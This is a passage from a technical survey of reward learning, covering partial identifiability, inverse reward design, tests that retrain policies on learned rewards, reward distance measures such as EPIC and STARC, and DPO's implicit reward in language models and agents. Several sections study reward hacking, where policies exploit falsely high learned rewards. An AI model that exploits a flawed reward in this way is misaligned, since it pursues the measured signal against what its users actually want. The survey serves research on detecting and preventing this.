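Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the worst-case objective into a general method for using rewards that the data do not fully determine. If the true reward is in the feasible set, the true regret of the worst-case policy is at most

minimum over π of (maximum over r in F of regret(π, r))

They call this number the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use. Skalse and colleagues' test checks only whether the data are sufficient, while this number also measures how much the missing information could worsen the result. When the number is too high, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more data or, if that isn't possible, accepting a weaker guarantee.

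The guarantee depends on a bound on the rewards. Without one, the feasible set contains arbitrarily large rewards, and every policy can have infinite worst-case regret. In the three-state target, with reward entries between −1 and 1, the worst-case policy chooses action a 55% of the time and guarantees a regret of at most 5.21. Allowing entries between −2 and 2 barely changes the policy, which chooses action a 53% of the time, but weakens the guarantee to 15.2. The demonstrations can't determine the right bound, so someone has to choose it.

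Computation is another obstacle, because evaluating a policy requires finding the reward under which its regret is largest. This means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general because such a function can have many separate peaks. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, therefore solves an easier problem, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, that any fitting reward allows and reports their midpoint, so the error is at most (M − m)/2. The data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

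In one example, a simulated person, Alice, values the objects on a three-lane road at 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The learner received one demonstration and five comparisons, and had to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. The rewards that fit the data gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking one of those rewards arbitrarily would have had a worst-case error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so the data didn't establish which policy Alice prefers, and a learner that relied on one arbitrary reward couldn't have known this.

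### Inverse reward design

An earlier proposal applies caution to rewards that people write by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and only for the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those environments:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

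β measures how good the designer is at this. The agent combines the formula with a prior to get a probability for each possible true reward. One approximation turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The agent works out what the written reward would make it do in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations.

The same idea applies to a learned reward. In the three-state example, an agent that treated the fitted reward as evidence about the source alone would consider the fitted and true rewards equally likely if its prior did. It would then know that it couldn't rely on the fitted reward after the swap.

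Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds where a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava. The other robot sampled possible true rewards and chose the path with the best worst-case total. Every possible value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so this robot treated the value as unknown and mostly avoided lava. This also worked when the robot had 50 raw sensor features instead of a lava detector. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify the terrain as dirt, grass or target, since it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

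The experiment measured only how often the robot entered lava. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show what a robot loses by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The planner in "Inverse Reward Design" maximises worst-case return, so it needs a reference point for comparing returns across candidate rewards. If the agent sets the value of one option to zero under every candidate reward, it will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. In the paper's tests, the best reference was the average behaviour that the written reward produced in training, but the paper suggests that the right choice will vary with the situation. Minimising worst-case regret doesn't require choosing a reference point, because regret compares each policy with the best one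 under the same reward.

### Caution or averaging

A year later, two of the same researchers switched to averaging. In Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, people wrote a separate reward for each training environment. The method combined these into one probability distribution over rewards, and the robot planned with its mean. In user studies with a gridworld and a robot arm, writing separate rewards took 51% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and regret in new environments was 70% lower on average. Planning with the mean worked well because the training environments together covered most of what mattered. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores any remaining uncertainty.

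Averaging over the rewards that still fit can lead to large losses when the target environment contains something new. Suppose that crossing some unfamiliar terrain has a return of either −5 or +5, with equal probability, and that going round it has a return of −1. An agent that maximises its average return crosses, because crossing averages 0. An agent that maximises its worst-case return takes the detour, because crossing could return −5.

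An agent that minimises its worst-case regret randomises between crossing and taking the detour. Crossing has a regret of 4 if the terrain is bad, and the detour has a regret of 6 if the terrain is good, so the agent crosses 60% of the time. Minimising worst-case regret can therefore be risky, because it treats missing the gold as a loss, just like falling into the lava. If the terrain might destroy the robot, it is better to maximise the worst-case return.

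Averaging makes most sense when mistakes are small and recoverable and the prior reflects knowledge of the expert. It fails when the prior is only a convention, as with the centroid that chose *a* after the swap, or when a rare disaster hardly changes the mean. Caution works best when some option is acceptable under every plausible reward, such as stopping the van at the side of the road. It can fail if the feasible set contains extreme rewards that nobody could have, because guarding against them may mean giving up nearly everything useful.

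In the three-state target, each action is badly wrong under at least one fitting reward, so hedging limits the loss but can't avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using this kind of uncertainty well. Here it would be enough to ask whether the expert would rather choose a and land in B, or choose b and land in A.

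## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

Since a good fit to the demonstrations is weak evidence that a reward will transfer, a learned reward needs tests that a bad one would fail. The following steps go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Compute the likelihood of demonstrations that the learner did not train on.
2. Train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward in the source environment.
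3. Simulate an expert with a known reward, learn a reward from its demonstrations, change the dynamics, and train a new policy on the learned reward.
4. Score that policy with the true reward, next to a policy trained on the true reward, a copy of the expert's policy and a random policy.

The three-state example already has a simulated expert with a known reward, so every step is easy to carry out there.

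| | Log-likelihood per choice, source | True return, source | True return, a and b swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.41 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Fitted reward | −0.41 | 4.74 | −4.74 |
| Copied policy | −0.41 | 3.39 | −3.39 |
| Random policy | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The log-likelihood is the average log of the probability predicted for the expert's choice in S, so values closer to zero are better. The fitted reward passes both tests in the source and fails only after the swap, when it does worse than both copying the expert and acting at random.

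### What held-out demonstrations can reveal

A poor likelihood on held-out data may mean that the learner overfitted a small dataset, or that the form of the reward leaves out something the expert cares about, such as fuel. A good likelihood shows only that the reward is close to the feasible set, and only for situations like those in the held-out data. It is better to hold out whole trips than random moments, because otherwise almost identical moments from the same trip end up in the training data.

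This step is much more powerful if the expert demonstrated under several dynamics and the learner holds out one environment entirely. In the swapped environment, the fitted reward's log-likelihood is −1.70, far worse than guessing. The learner can use this check to test transfer on a human's own demonstrations without a known reward, then refit the reward using all the data.

### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

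Many methods train a policy alongside the reward, but that policy's performance may not show how good the reward is. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) also trained new policies on the finished rewards, using the maze whose wall moves. The table gives mean true returns, with those for the new policies averaged over nine training runs.

| | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
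|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, action-dependent | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

New policies trained on either adversarial reward fail in the same maze, even before the wall has moved, although the policies trained alongside the rewards do very well there. Discriminator forgetting would produce this pattern, though Gleave and colleagues conclude only that the rewards seem reasonable on the original policy's transitions. The state-only reward had transferred well in Fu and colleagues' experiments, so one successful run of a method is not a good reason to skip training a new policy on the learned reward.

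McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the same problem for rewards learned from preferences. They trained an agent, the sampler, on the current learned reward while a simulated judge compared short clips of its behaviour. The judge usually preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and they updated the learned reward to fit these preferences. They then froze the learned reward, used it to train a new agent (the relearner) from a random starting policy, and scored both agents with the true reward.

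In a Half-Cheetah experiment with 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips per run, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. More training improved the samplers' performance but worsened the relearners'.

The clips may explain this result. With 1 million steps of practice, they covered the range from bad to good running fairly evenly. With 8 million, nearly all of them showed good running. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this left the reward network with little data about how bad running turns into good running, which is information a new agent needs because it starts out running badly. If they are right, expert demonstrations should be at least as risky, since they contain hardly any bad behaviour.

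Another experiment shows that the design of the reward model can greatly affect relearning. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid, split into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler rarely left that room, so the learner had little data about the outer one. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With the average of five networks, each trained on a resampled version of the data, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

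Single networks sometimes gave squares in the outer room a higher reward than any square in the inner room, and a relearner would then head for them. Averaging across networks lowered these false peaks but hardly changed the samplers' performance, so anyone looking only at the samplers would have missed the difference. The relearners' failures can't be due to poor policy training, because McKinney and colleagues computed the policies directly from the rewards in this experiment.

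Both environments are simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that what helped there may not help at a larger scale. In a smaller grid, extra training for the sampler did not visibly harm relearners.

### Training for longer

A new policy can also do well at first and then get worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward written by a person and learn a correction g to add to it:

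repaired reward(s,a,s′) = written reward(s,a,s′) + g(s,a,s′)

In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few expert demonstrations. They then fit g to simulated preferences between the trajectories. The training loss discourages changes where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's.

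They then trained new policies on the repaired rewards in simulators of highway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with three random seeds each. The new policies were near-optimal in all three. Longer training either made no difference or helped in the traffic and pandemic simulators. In insulin dosing, performance eventually got worse when training lasted substantially longer than it had during the repair.

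Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible in the same environment but hard to do after the dynamics change, because nobody knows how many steps the new task needs. The deterioration may mean that the repaired reward is too high somewhere that a policy reaches only after long training, so it makes sense to continue the test well after the learned return has levelled off. With a simulated expert, the tester can also plot the true return and check whether it starts to fall while the learned return keeps rising.

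### Choosing the simulated expert and the new dynamics

Retraining in the source environment can't reveal a learned reward's mistakes about options that a good policy there never takes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either reward. If A becomes unreachable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the user's least favourite.

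Measuring regret after the dynamics change requires knowing the true reward, so the expert has to be simulated. The test therefore applies to the method, the source environment and the number of demonstrations, not to the particular reward inferred from a human. Its usefulness depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real case.

A badly chosen simulated expert can make a method look better than it is. If the expert in the three-state example actually earned 0.9 for choosing a and −0.9 for choosing b, the fitted reward would be exactly right and pass every test. A state-only learner passes the swap test if the simulated expert's reward depends only on states, but fails badly if the expert also loses 3 points for the effort of choosing a. The simulated experts should therefore include some that violate the learner's assumptions and some that make systematic mistakes.

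The new dynamics need to be chosen just as carefully. The fitted reward gives the right policy as long as the actions swap effects less than half the time, so it would pass tests with swap rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. It would fail a test in which the actions always swap effects. The faulty state-only reward with 5 in S would pass that test, but it fails when b leaves the agent in S. A good set of tests includes changes at least as large as any likely in use, and changes that let the agent stay in a state it previously had to leave.

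The comparison policies help to interpret the results. If a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget also does badly, the fault may lie with the optimiser, and the test gives little information about the learned reward. If the copied policy does as well as the new one, learning a reward brought no benefit. A convenient scale sets random behaviour to 0 and training on the true reward to 1:

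score = (return − random return) / (true-reward return − random return)

The fitted reward scores 1 in the source environment and −1 after the swap, while the copied policy scores 0.72 and −0.72. A good mean score over many environments can hide a failure like this, so the worst score matters too.

### Why a low error is not enough

Measuring a reward's error on a dataset and inferring the regret from that would take much less work. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when this inference works. They consider a single environment, so the failures they describe can occur even if the dynamics never change.

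They prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret, but how low it has to be depends on the data. A simple version of the argument uses ε for the average absolute error over the dataset. Suppose that every state-action pair makes up at least a share d of the data. Then the error for any one pair is at most ε/d. Discounted over an endless future, the error in a policy's return is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as large, and regret compares two policies, so

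regret ≤ 2ε / (d × (1 − γ))

If γ = 0.9 and the four pairs in the three-state example have equal shares, the limit is 80ε. With 10,000 equally shared pairs, it is 200,000ε, so the guarantee is useful only if the average error is tiny.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a learned reward can have that error and still lead to high regret. This can happen when some bad policy visits only state-action pairs that are very rare in the data. Suppose that choosing b and leaving B each make up 0.5% of the data, and that a learned reward is correct everywhere except that leaving B earns +1.5 instead of −1. Its average error is 0.0125, but its optimal policy always chooses b, which gives a true return of −4.74. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can remain when training penalises a policy for moving away from a reference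 policy.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four actions worth −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All the comparisons but one are between the two bad actions. The other compares the worst action with the action worth 0, and a noisy judge prefers the worst action 27% of the time. When that happens, the reward that best fits the data ranks a bad action first at least half the time. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1, however many comparisons the learner collects. A cautious policy avoids this by marking down actions whose value is uncertain, and its loss shrinks towards zero. But a cautious policy also needs relevant data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the regret of both greedy and cautious policies, and notes that a bound guarantees nothing when its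 measure of coverage is infinite.

Experiments with language models agree with the theory. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward's test-set accuracy was related to regret, but that rewards with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

When the true reward is known, one can also measure its distance from the learned reward directly. The usual first step is canonicalisation, which converts each reward to a standard form so that rewards that differ only in harmless ways, such as by potential shaping, become identical.

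Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), whose standard form is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The average is over a random action A and two independent random states S and S′, drawn from distributions that the user chooses. Shaping that raises the potential of s lowers both R(s,a,s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes the effect. The remaining terms do the same for s′ and remove any constant. With ρ for the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is

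√((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

In the three-state example, with uniform distributions, the standard form of the true reward is 0.9 for any step into A, −0.9 for any step into B and 0 for any step into S. The standard form of the fitted reward is 0.9 for choosing a in S and −0.9 for choosing b in S, wherever those actions lead, and 0 elsewhere. The distance between the two forms depends entirely on which transitions the user includes.

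| Transitions included | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those possible in the source | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination of state, action and next state | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those possible after the swap | −1 | 1 |

So although the EPIC formula contains no dynamics, a user who samples transitions only from the source environment will conclude that the fitted reward is perfect. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound that makes the requirement explicit:

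regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. For every transition, K times its share of the sample must be at least the probability that an optimal policy for either reward makes that transition at any given time. If the sample leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes in the target, no K is large enough and there is no bound. If every combination has an equal share of the sample, K is 18 in the example, but the bound is then over 1,600, while the largest possible regret is 9.47.

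They also built a reward called Mirage to make EPIC fail. It matches the true reward in the maze except around a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with transitions from a random agent, and almost zero with transitions from an expert. A mixture of the two raised the distance to 0.397, because its transitions often went around the wall and also strayed from the direct route. A new policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze. With the mixture, EPIC also gave distances below 0.06 for the two rewards that trained good policies there, and at least 0.4 for the two adversarial ones.

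EPIC can misjudge learned rewards because it evaluates them on jumps between arbitrary states, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, for which the learner had no data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which instead averages over next states drawn from a model of the dynamics. In a simulated arm task, policies trained on a reward learned by regression earned a return of 82, and those trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 33. With transitions from a random agent, EPIC placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the other.

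However, Wulfe and colleagues assume that the dynamics stay similar between learning and use, in which case DARD is right to ignore arbitrary rewards for impossible transitions. If the van can make transitions that the hatchback could not, arbitrary rewards for those transitions are a fault that the distance should reflect, so DARD needs a model of the van. DARD also works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robot control with very short time steps.

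Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove next-state redistribution as well as shaping. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. One member uses the value function V of any fixed policy, computed under the reward in question:

c(R)(s,a) = average over s′ of [R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

It then divides each result by its length to remove differences in scale, and measures the distance between them. In the three-state example, if the fixed policy chooses a and b equally often, V under the true reward is 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B. Under the fitted reward, V is 0 in all three states.

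| | c for a in S | c for b in S | c for leaving A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, source | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Fitted reward, source | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| True reward, after the swap | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fitted reward, after the swap | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

The distance is 0 in the source and 2, the maximum, after the swap. This matches the result of retraining but doesn't require training a policy. It also shows that the calculation must use the target's dynamics.

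Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. They also prove that the worst-case regret, as a share of the range of possible returns, has upper and lower limits proportional to the distance. EPIC has no such guarantee, because a reward can have large entries even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the STARC distance above correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

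In large environments, STARC distances have to be estimated by sampling, and noise inflates the small ones. In the same arm task, the estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose actual distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward, whose actual distance is 2. The order was right, so such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but accepting a reward because its estimated distance falls below some threshold would be unwise.

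When a reward is learned from a human, there is usually no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and treating agreement as a sign that the rewards are right. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a bias. For example, unrestricted adversarial IRL and Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for soft-optimal experts are very different methods, but both lead to the log-policy reward, which only reproduces the expert's old behaviour.

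### Symptoms, causes and remedies

No single test identifies a cause with certainty, but the pattern of passes and failures narrows the possibilities.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Poor likelihood on held-out demonstrations from the source | Too few demonstrations, a reward form that is too narrow, or a wrong model of the expert | Collect more demonstrations; add known action costs; observe the expert on tasks with known rewards |
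| Good likelihood in the source, poor likelihood in a held-out environment | The reward has absorbed the source dynamics | Fit one reward to both environments; restrict it to states if the expert cares only about states |
| The original policy does well, but a new one fails in the source | Too little data on bad behaviour, or discriminator forgetting | Keep samples from early policies; average several reward networks; vary the starting points |
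| The true return falls during long training while the learned return rises | False high rewards in rarely visited states | Find the states that the policy has moved to and collect data there |
| A new policy does well in the source but fails under new dynamics, where the true reward works | Shaping or redistribution tied to the source dynamics, or rewards that the source leaves undetermined | Collect demonstrations where actions have clearly different effects |
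| Policies trained on the true reward also fail | A weak optimiser or too little training | Fix the training before judging the reward |
| The new policy is no better than the copied one | A reward close to the log-policy reward, or a target where the expert's old behaviour still works | Test a larger change in dynamics; use the copy if it is good enough |
| A small EPIC distance, but retraining fails | The sample leaves out transitions that matter in the target | Mix expert and random behaviour; use target dynamics |
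| Several rewards fit equally well but imply different policies in the target | Ambiguity that the demonstrations cannot resolve | Ask the expert about the disputed choice; otherwise use a cautious policy |

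## Rewards learned for language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. These dynamics are known in advance and don't change as long as the model only writes, so shaping that depends on them does no harm.

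The situation is different when something responds to the text. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, separates two levels of decision. Within a turn, the model adds tokens. Between turns, a user, a tool or a piece of software reacts, often unpredictably. A search algorithm can list possible continuations of a maths solution in advance, but an agent can't list what a website will return. The dynamics can change between turns, for example when an update gives a command a new effect.

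### The implicit reward of DPO

Developers often train language models on human comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to maximise this reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model. With β for the weight on the penalty, the best policy for a reward r(x,y), where x is the prompt and y the response, is

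π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is DPO's implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO adjusts the language model until the implicit rewards predict people's choices. Suppose β is 1 and training triples the probability of one response and halves that of another. The implicit rewards are then log 3 and log 0.5, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is 3/(3 + 0.5), or 86%.

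Rafailov and colleagues work out what this log-ratio means for a single token:

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right side is the reward plus potential shaping, with the value function as the potential and no discounting. It is the advantage measured relative to the reference model, so it is closely related to the reward that unrestricted adversarial IRL learns. When summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The implicit reward therefore ranks responses to the same prompt as r does. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any token-level reward has an equivalent of this form.

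The shaping can even be useful, because it moves credit to the tokens that matter. One example used a summary of a post about a job offer, altered to change the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The implicit reward distinguished the tokens with these two errors from the other tokens, which had similar scores. This was a qualitative check on a small model.

### When a command changes its effect

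Suppose an assistant can delete a file with either of two commands. In the current software, "remove" moves the file to a recycle bin and "clear" destroys it. At the end, the user's true reward is +1 if the file is recoverable and −1 if it isn't. The reference model chooses each command half the time, and β is 1.

With enough comparisons, DPO produces an assistant that chooses "remove" 88% of the time. The implicit reward is log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 for "remove" and log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43 for "clear", and no later reward depends on what happened to the file. If an update swaps what the two commands do, "remove" still gets a reward of 0.57, although it now destroys the file. The fitted reward in the three-state example failed in the same way.

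Training a new model on the implicit reward doesn't help. With the same β and reference model, the KL penalty cancels the reference model's part of the implicit reward. This leaves the log-policy reward plus an entropy bonus, so the new model copies the DPO-trained one however the software behaves.

Random responses from the environment cause another problem, because the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that each action has one known result. If "remove" occasionally fails, two transcripts can contain the same command but different outcomes. The user prefers the transcript in which the file survived, but both receive the same implicit reward because it is computed only from the assistant's tokens.

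A separate reward model takes the whole transcript as input, including the software's reply, so it can distinguish these outcomes. It could learn to reward a recoverable file regardless of the command. But under the old software, the word "remove" and the message that the file is in the bin always appear together, so comparisons collected there fit a reward for the command and a reward for the result equally well. Separating the reward from the policy therefore makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it.

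### Changes in wording

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The only difference was that the implicit models computed the reward from token probabilities, while the explicit models applied a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the text.

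In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had caused the implicit rewards to rank the paraphrases backwards.

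They then trained on two real datasets, one of general chat and one of maths, using six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. For chat, they changed the wording by paraphrasing the test responses or translating them into French or Spanish, and changed the subject by testing on maths and code. For maths, they used another set of maths problems as the change in wording, and chat and code as the change of subject. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly.

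| Training data | Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | New subject | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | New subject | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Neither separate reward models nor implicit rewards are more robust in general. The separate models did better with new wording, but the implicit rewards did clearly better when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code.

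Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. Write h(y) for the network's representation of a response, and suppose training leaves these representations fixed. One training step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ then changes the separate model's reward for another response y in proportion to

h(y) · (h(y⁺) − h(y⁻))

The reward rises for any response whose representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with the preferred response. Representations tend to capture meaning, so a training step that favours "Yes" also helps "Absolutely". The implicit reward can favour "Yes" only by making it more probable, which may make "Absolutely" less probable because either word could fill the same position. In a simplified setting with one-token responses,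 Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 50%, no matter how long training lasts.

Another experiment tested the rival explanation that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must be able to write good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the separate model on 98.0%, although the language model behind the implicit reward could not produce a single correct route.

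These experiments measured how often a reward ranked two finished texts correctly. None of them changed the dynamics or trained a new policy on the rewards. Robustness to paraphrase would not protect the file assistant, because the update changes only the consequence of "remove", not the word itself.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Other researchers learn rewards from expert texts instead of comparisons. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added an IRL objective to ordinary next-token training and checked how well the extracted rewards correlated with measures of task performance. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied IRL to models trained with RLHF, to reconstruct what their training had rewarded, and found that the reward was not uniquely identifiable. *IR³* (2026), also intended for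 auditing, fits a separate reward network because DPO's implicit reward is tied to the policy's own probabilities and is hard to decompose. An auditor may learn a lot from such a reward even if no model is trained on it.

Most of the methods for teaching models to reason train the reward and the policy together. In Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), *Escaping the Verifier*, one language model both answers questions and acts as a critic, trained to distinguish its own answers from an expert's. A critic that saw one answer at a time would end up guessing at random once the policy matched the expert, much like GAIL's discriminator. Cai and colleagues therefore show it both answers and let it label them a tie. They also keep old answers in the critic's training data to prevent forgetting. On a set of maths problems, accuracy was 8.2 points higher than with the best alternative that had no answer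 checker. But the critic can't score answers to a question no expert has answered, because it needs an expert answer for comparison. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also trains its judge alongside the policy, using only reference answers.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted adversarial IRL to written reasoning. To stop the discriminator from merely recognising the expert's style, they counted the policy's reasoning as a good example whenever it reached the expert's answer, and added corrupted expert reasoning to the bad examples. Policies trained alongside the reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine model-dataset combinations when the best of three versions of the reward was chosen for each. A version that scored every token was less stable.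 With one model on school maths, it achieved 38.4% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for a version that scored only the end of the reasoning.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the rewards transfer, by using rewards learned with two other language models, on the same or different datasets, to pick the best of 16 answers from a fine-tuned model. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rewards contain reusable information about correct reasoning. But choosing among 16 answers is a much weaker test than training, which can push a policy towards text that no existing model would write.

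Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a retraining test in *rePIRL*. They learned a token-level reward while training a policy, using solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as demonstrations. They then froze the reward and used it to train a fresh copy of the base model on another set of maths problems, without telling it which answers were correct. The new policy improved substantially and did about as well as one trained on checked answers. The reward was therefore useful to a policy other than the one it was learned with, unlike the adversarial IRL reward in the maze.

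However, the new policy started from the same base model as the old one, and each token still had the same effect. The reward also depended partly on checked answers, because the method added the first policy's correct solutions to the expert data. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a policy on the learned reward without the usual bonus for correct answers. They took its success as a sign that they had recovered the expert's underlying reward, but many other rewards could have led to the same improvement.

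### Interactive environments

Choudhury's method, InversePRM, learns a reward from demonstrations in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The method alternates between updating the reward and training the agent on it. The resulting agent succeeded in 86.6% of games outside the training distribution, compared with 63.4% for an agent trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and 91.0% for the expert. Choudhury argues that the fine-tuned agent did worse because it struggled to recover once it had left the expert's path, whereas the InversePRM agent had practised correcting its mistakes.

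The games were new, but Choudhury does not report changing what any command did. The learned score is also a Q-function, so the score for using the microwave depends on what the microwave did during training. InversePRM trains the agent directly on this score instead of extracting a one-step reward from it.

A learned score can fail in this game even when the dynamics stay fixed. Choudhury trained a score on 10,000 game runs, using a related method that learned from success and failure instead of demonstrations. As the agent trained further, its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its learned score kept rising. Several scores trained on different parts of the data all rose, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

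*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward as code, based on expert trajectories. In BabyAI, a simulated grid with instructions in words, *GRACE* trained policies on the recovered rewards by reinforcement learning. Some policies failed to learn the right behaviour because the reward gave too little guidance along the way. Asking the language model to add shaping terms helped. Code has an advantage for transfer because a person can read it and check whether it rewards a command or the result.

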